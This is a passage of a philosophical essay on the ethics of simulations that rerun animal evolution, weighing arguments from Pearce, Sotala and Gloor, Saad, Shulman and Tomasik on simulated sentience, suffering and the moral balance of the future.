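Simulated animals may not feel anything. On his website HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce holds that there is no evidence that simulated people would be conscious, any more than a simulated hurricane feels wet. A supporter of simulated minds would answer that being wet depends on water, while feeling may depend on how information flows through a system, which a simulation reproduces. If simulated animals feel nothing, the number of simulated lives has no moral significance.

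Pearce also doubts that an advanced civilisation would choose to do it. Few people would support bringing back the past suffering of Darwinian life if the project were described that way. Yet he notes on HedWeb that a significant minority of futurists say they would run an "ancestor simulation" of their own forebears. He finds it hard to believe that such a momentous decision would depend on the wording of the question. Perhaps it wouldn't, but people today accept factory farming while objecting to cruelty to animals, so a project's wording or visibility may matter more than he hopes.

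Efficiency is another reason to expect few full replays. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people keep animals in factory farms because it is a cheap way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Similarly, someone who wanted to produce intelligence would skip the worms to save computation. But some shortcuts, such as shorter tests, save computation without saving lives. The argument also doesn't apply to researchers who want to find out how evolution works, because they want to study the animals themselves.

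A superintelligent AI might be able to answer such questions without a large simulation, for example by working out how often intelligence evolves from a theory or a small sample. Saad warns against relying on this, because large research simulations may become available before any system clever enough to replace them. He also thinks simulated testing can be ethically better than real testing, for example by reducing participants' suffering. That benefit doesn't apply here, because nobody is proposing to rerun animal evolution on a real planet, so the simulation wouldn't replace a real test.

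The simulated animals might not need to suffer even if they can feel. Pearce has argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which some states feel less good than others but none feels bad. A programmer could try to build this into the first worms, but the animals' motives would evolve during the rerun. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain helps guide behaviour, and that its evolution suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. Pain could then evolve again inside the simulation, unless the programmer could recognise it in a nervous system that nobody had designed and select against it.

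Other arguments concern the balance of happiness and suffering across the whole future. Shulman argued in 2012 that civilisations might devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If both take the same energy, even a weak preference for pleasure would make the total positive, and the amounts produced this way would far exceed anything simulated animals felt. Sotala and Gloor reply that the same technology would let a civilisation produce optimised suffering to extort others. Even if Shulman is right, the animals in a rerun would be no better off. Their suffering would only be small compared with the happiness elsewhere, and someone who thinks that happiness for some cannot make up for the suffering of others would not accept that as compensation.

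Tomasik does not expect opponents of such simulations to be able to stop them, because he thinks the people who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the power. He recommends that people who want to reduce suffering agree not to obstruct space colonisation in return for a say over particular uses of it, including whether anyone creates simulations that contain suffering. In a rerun, they could have a say over how many animals there are, how long each one lives, how it dies and whether the smallest ones need brains.
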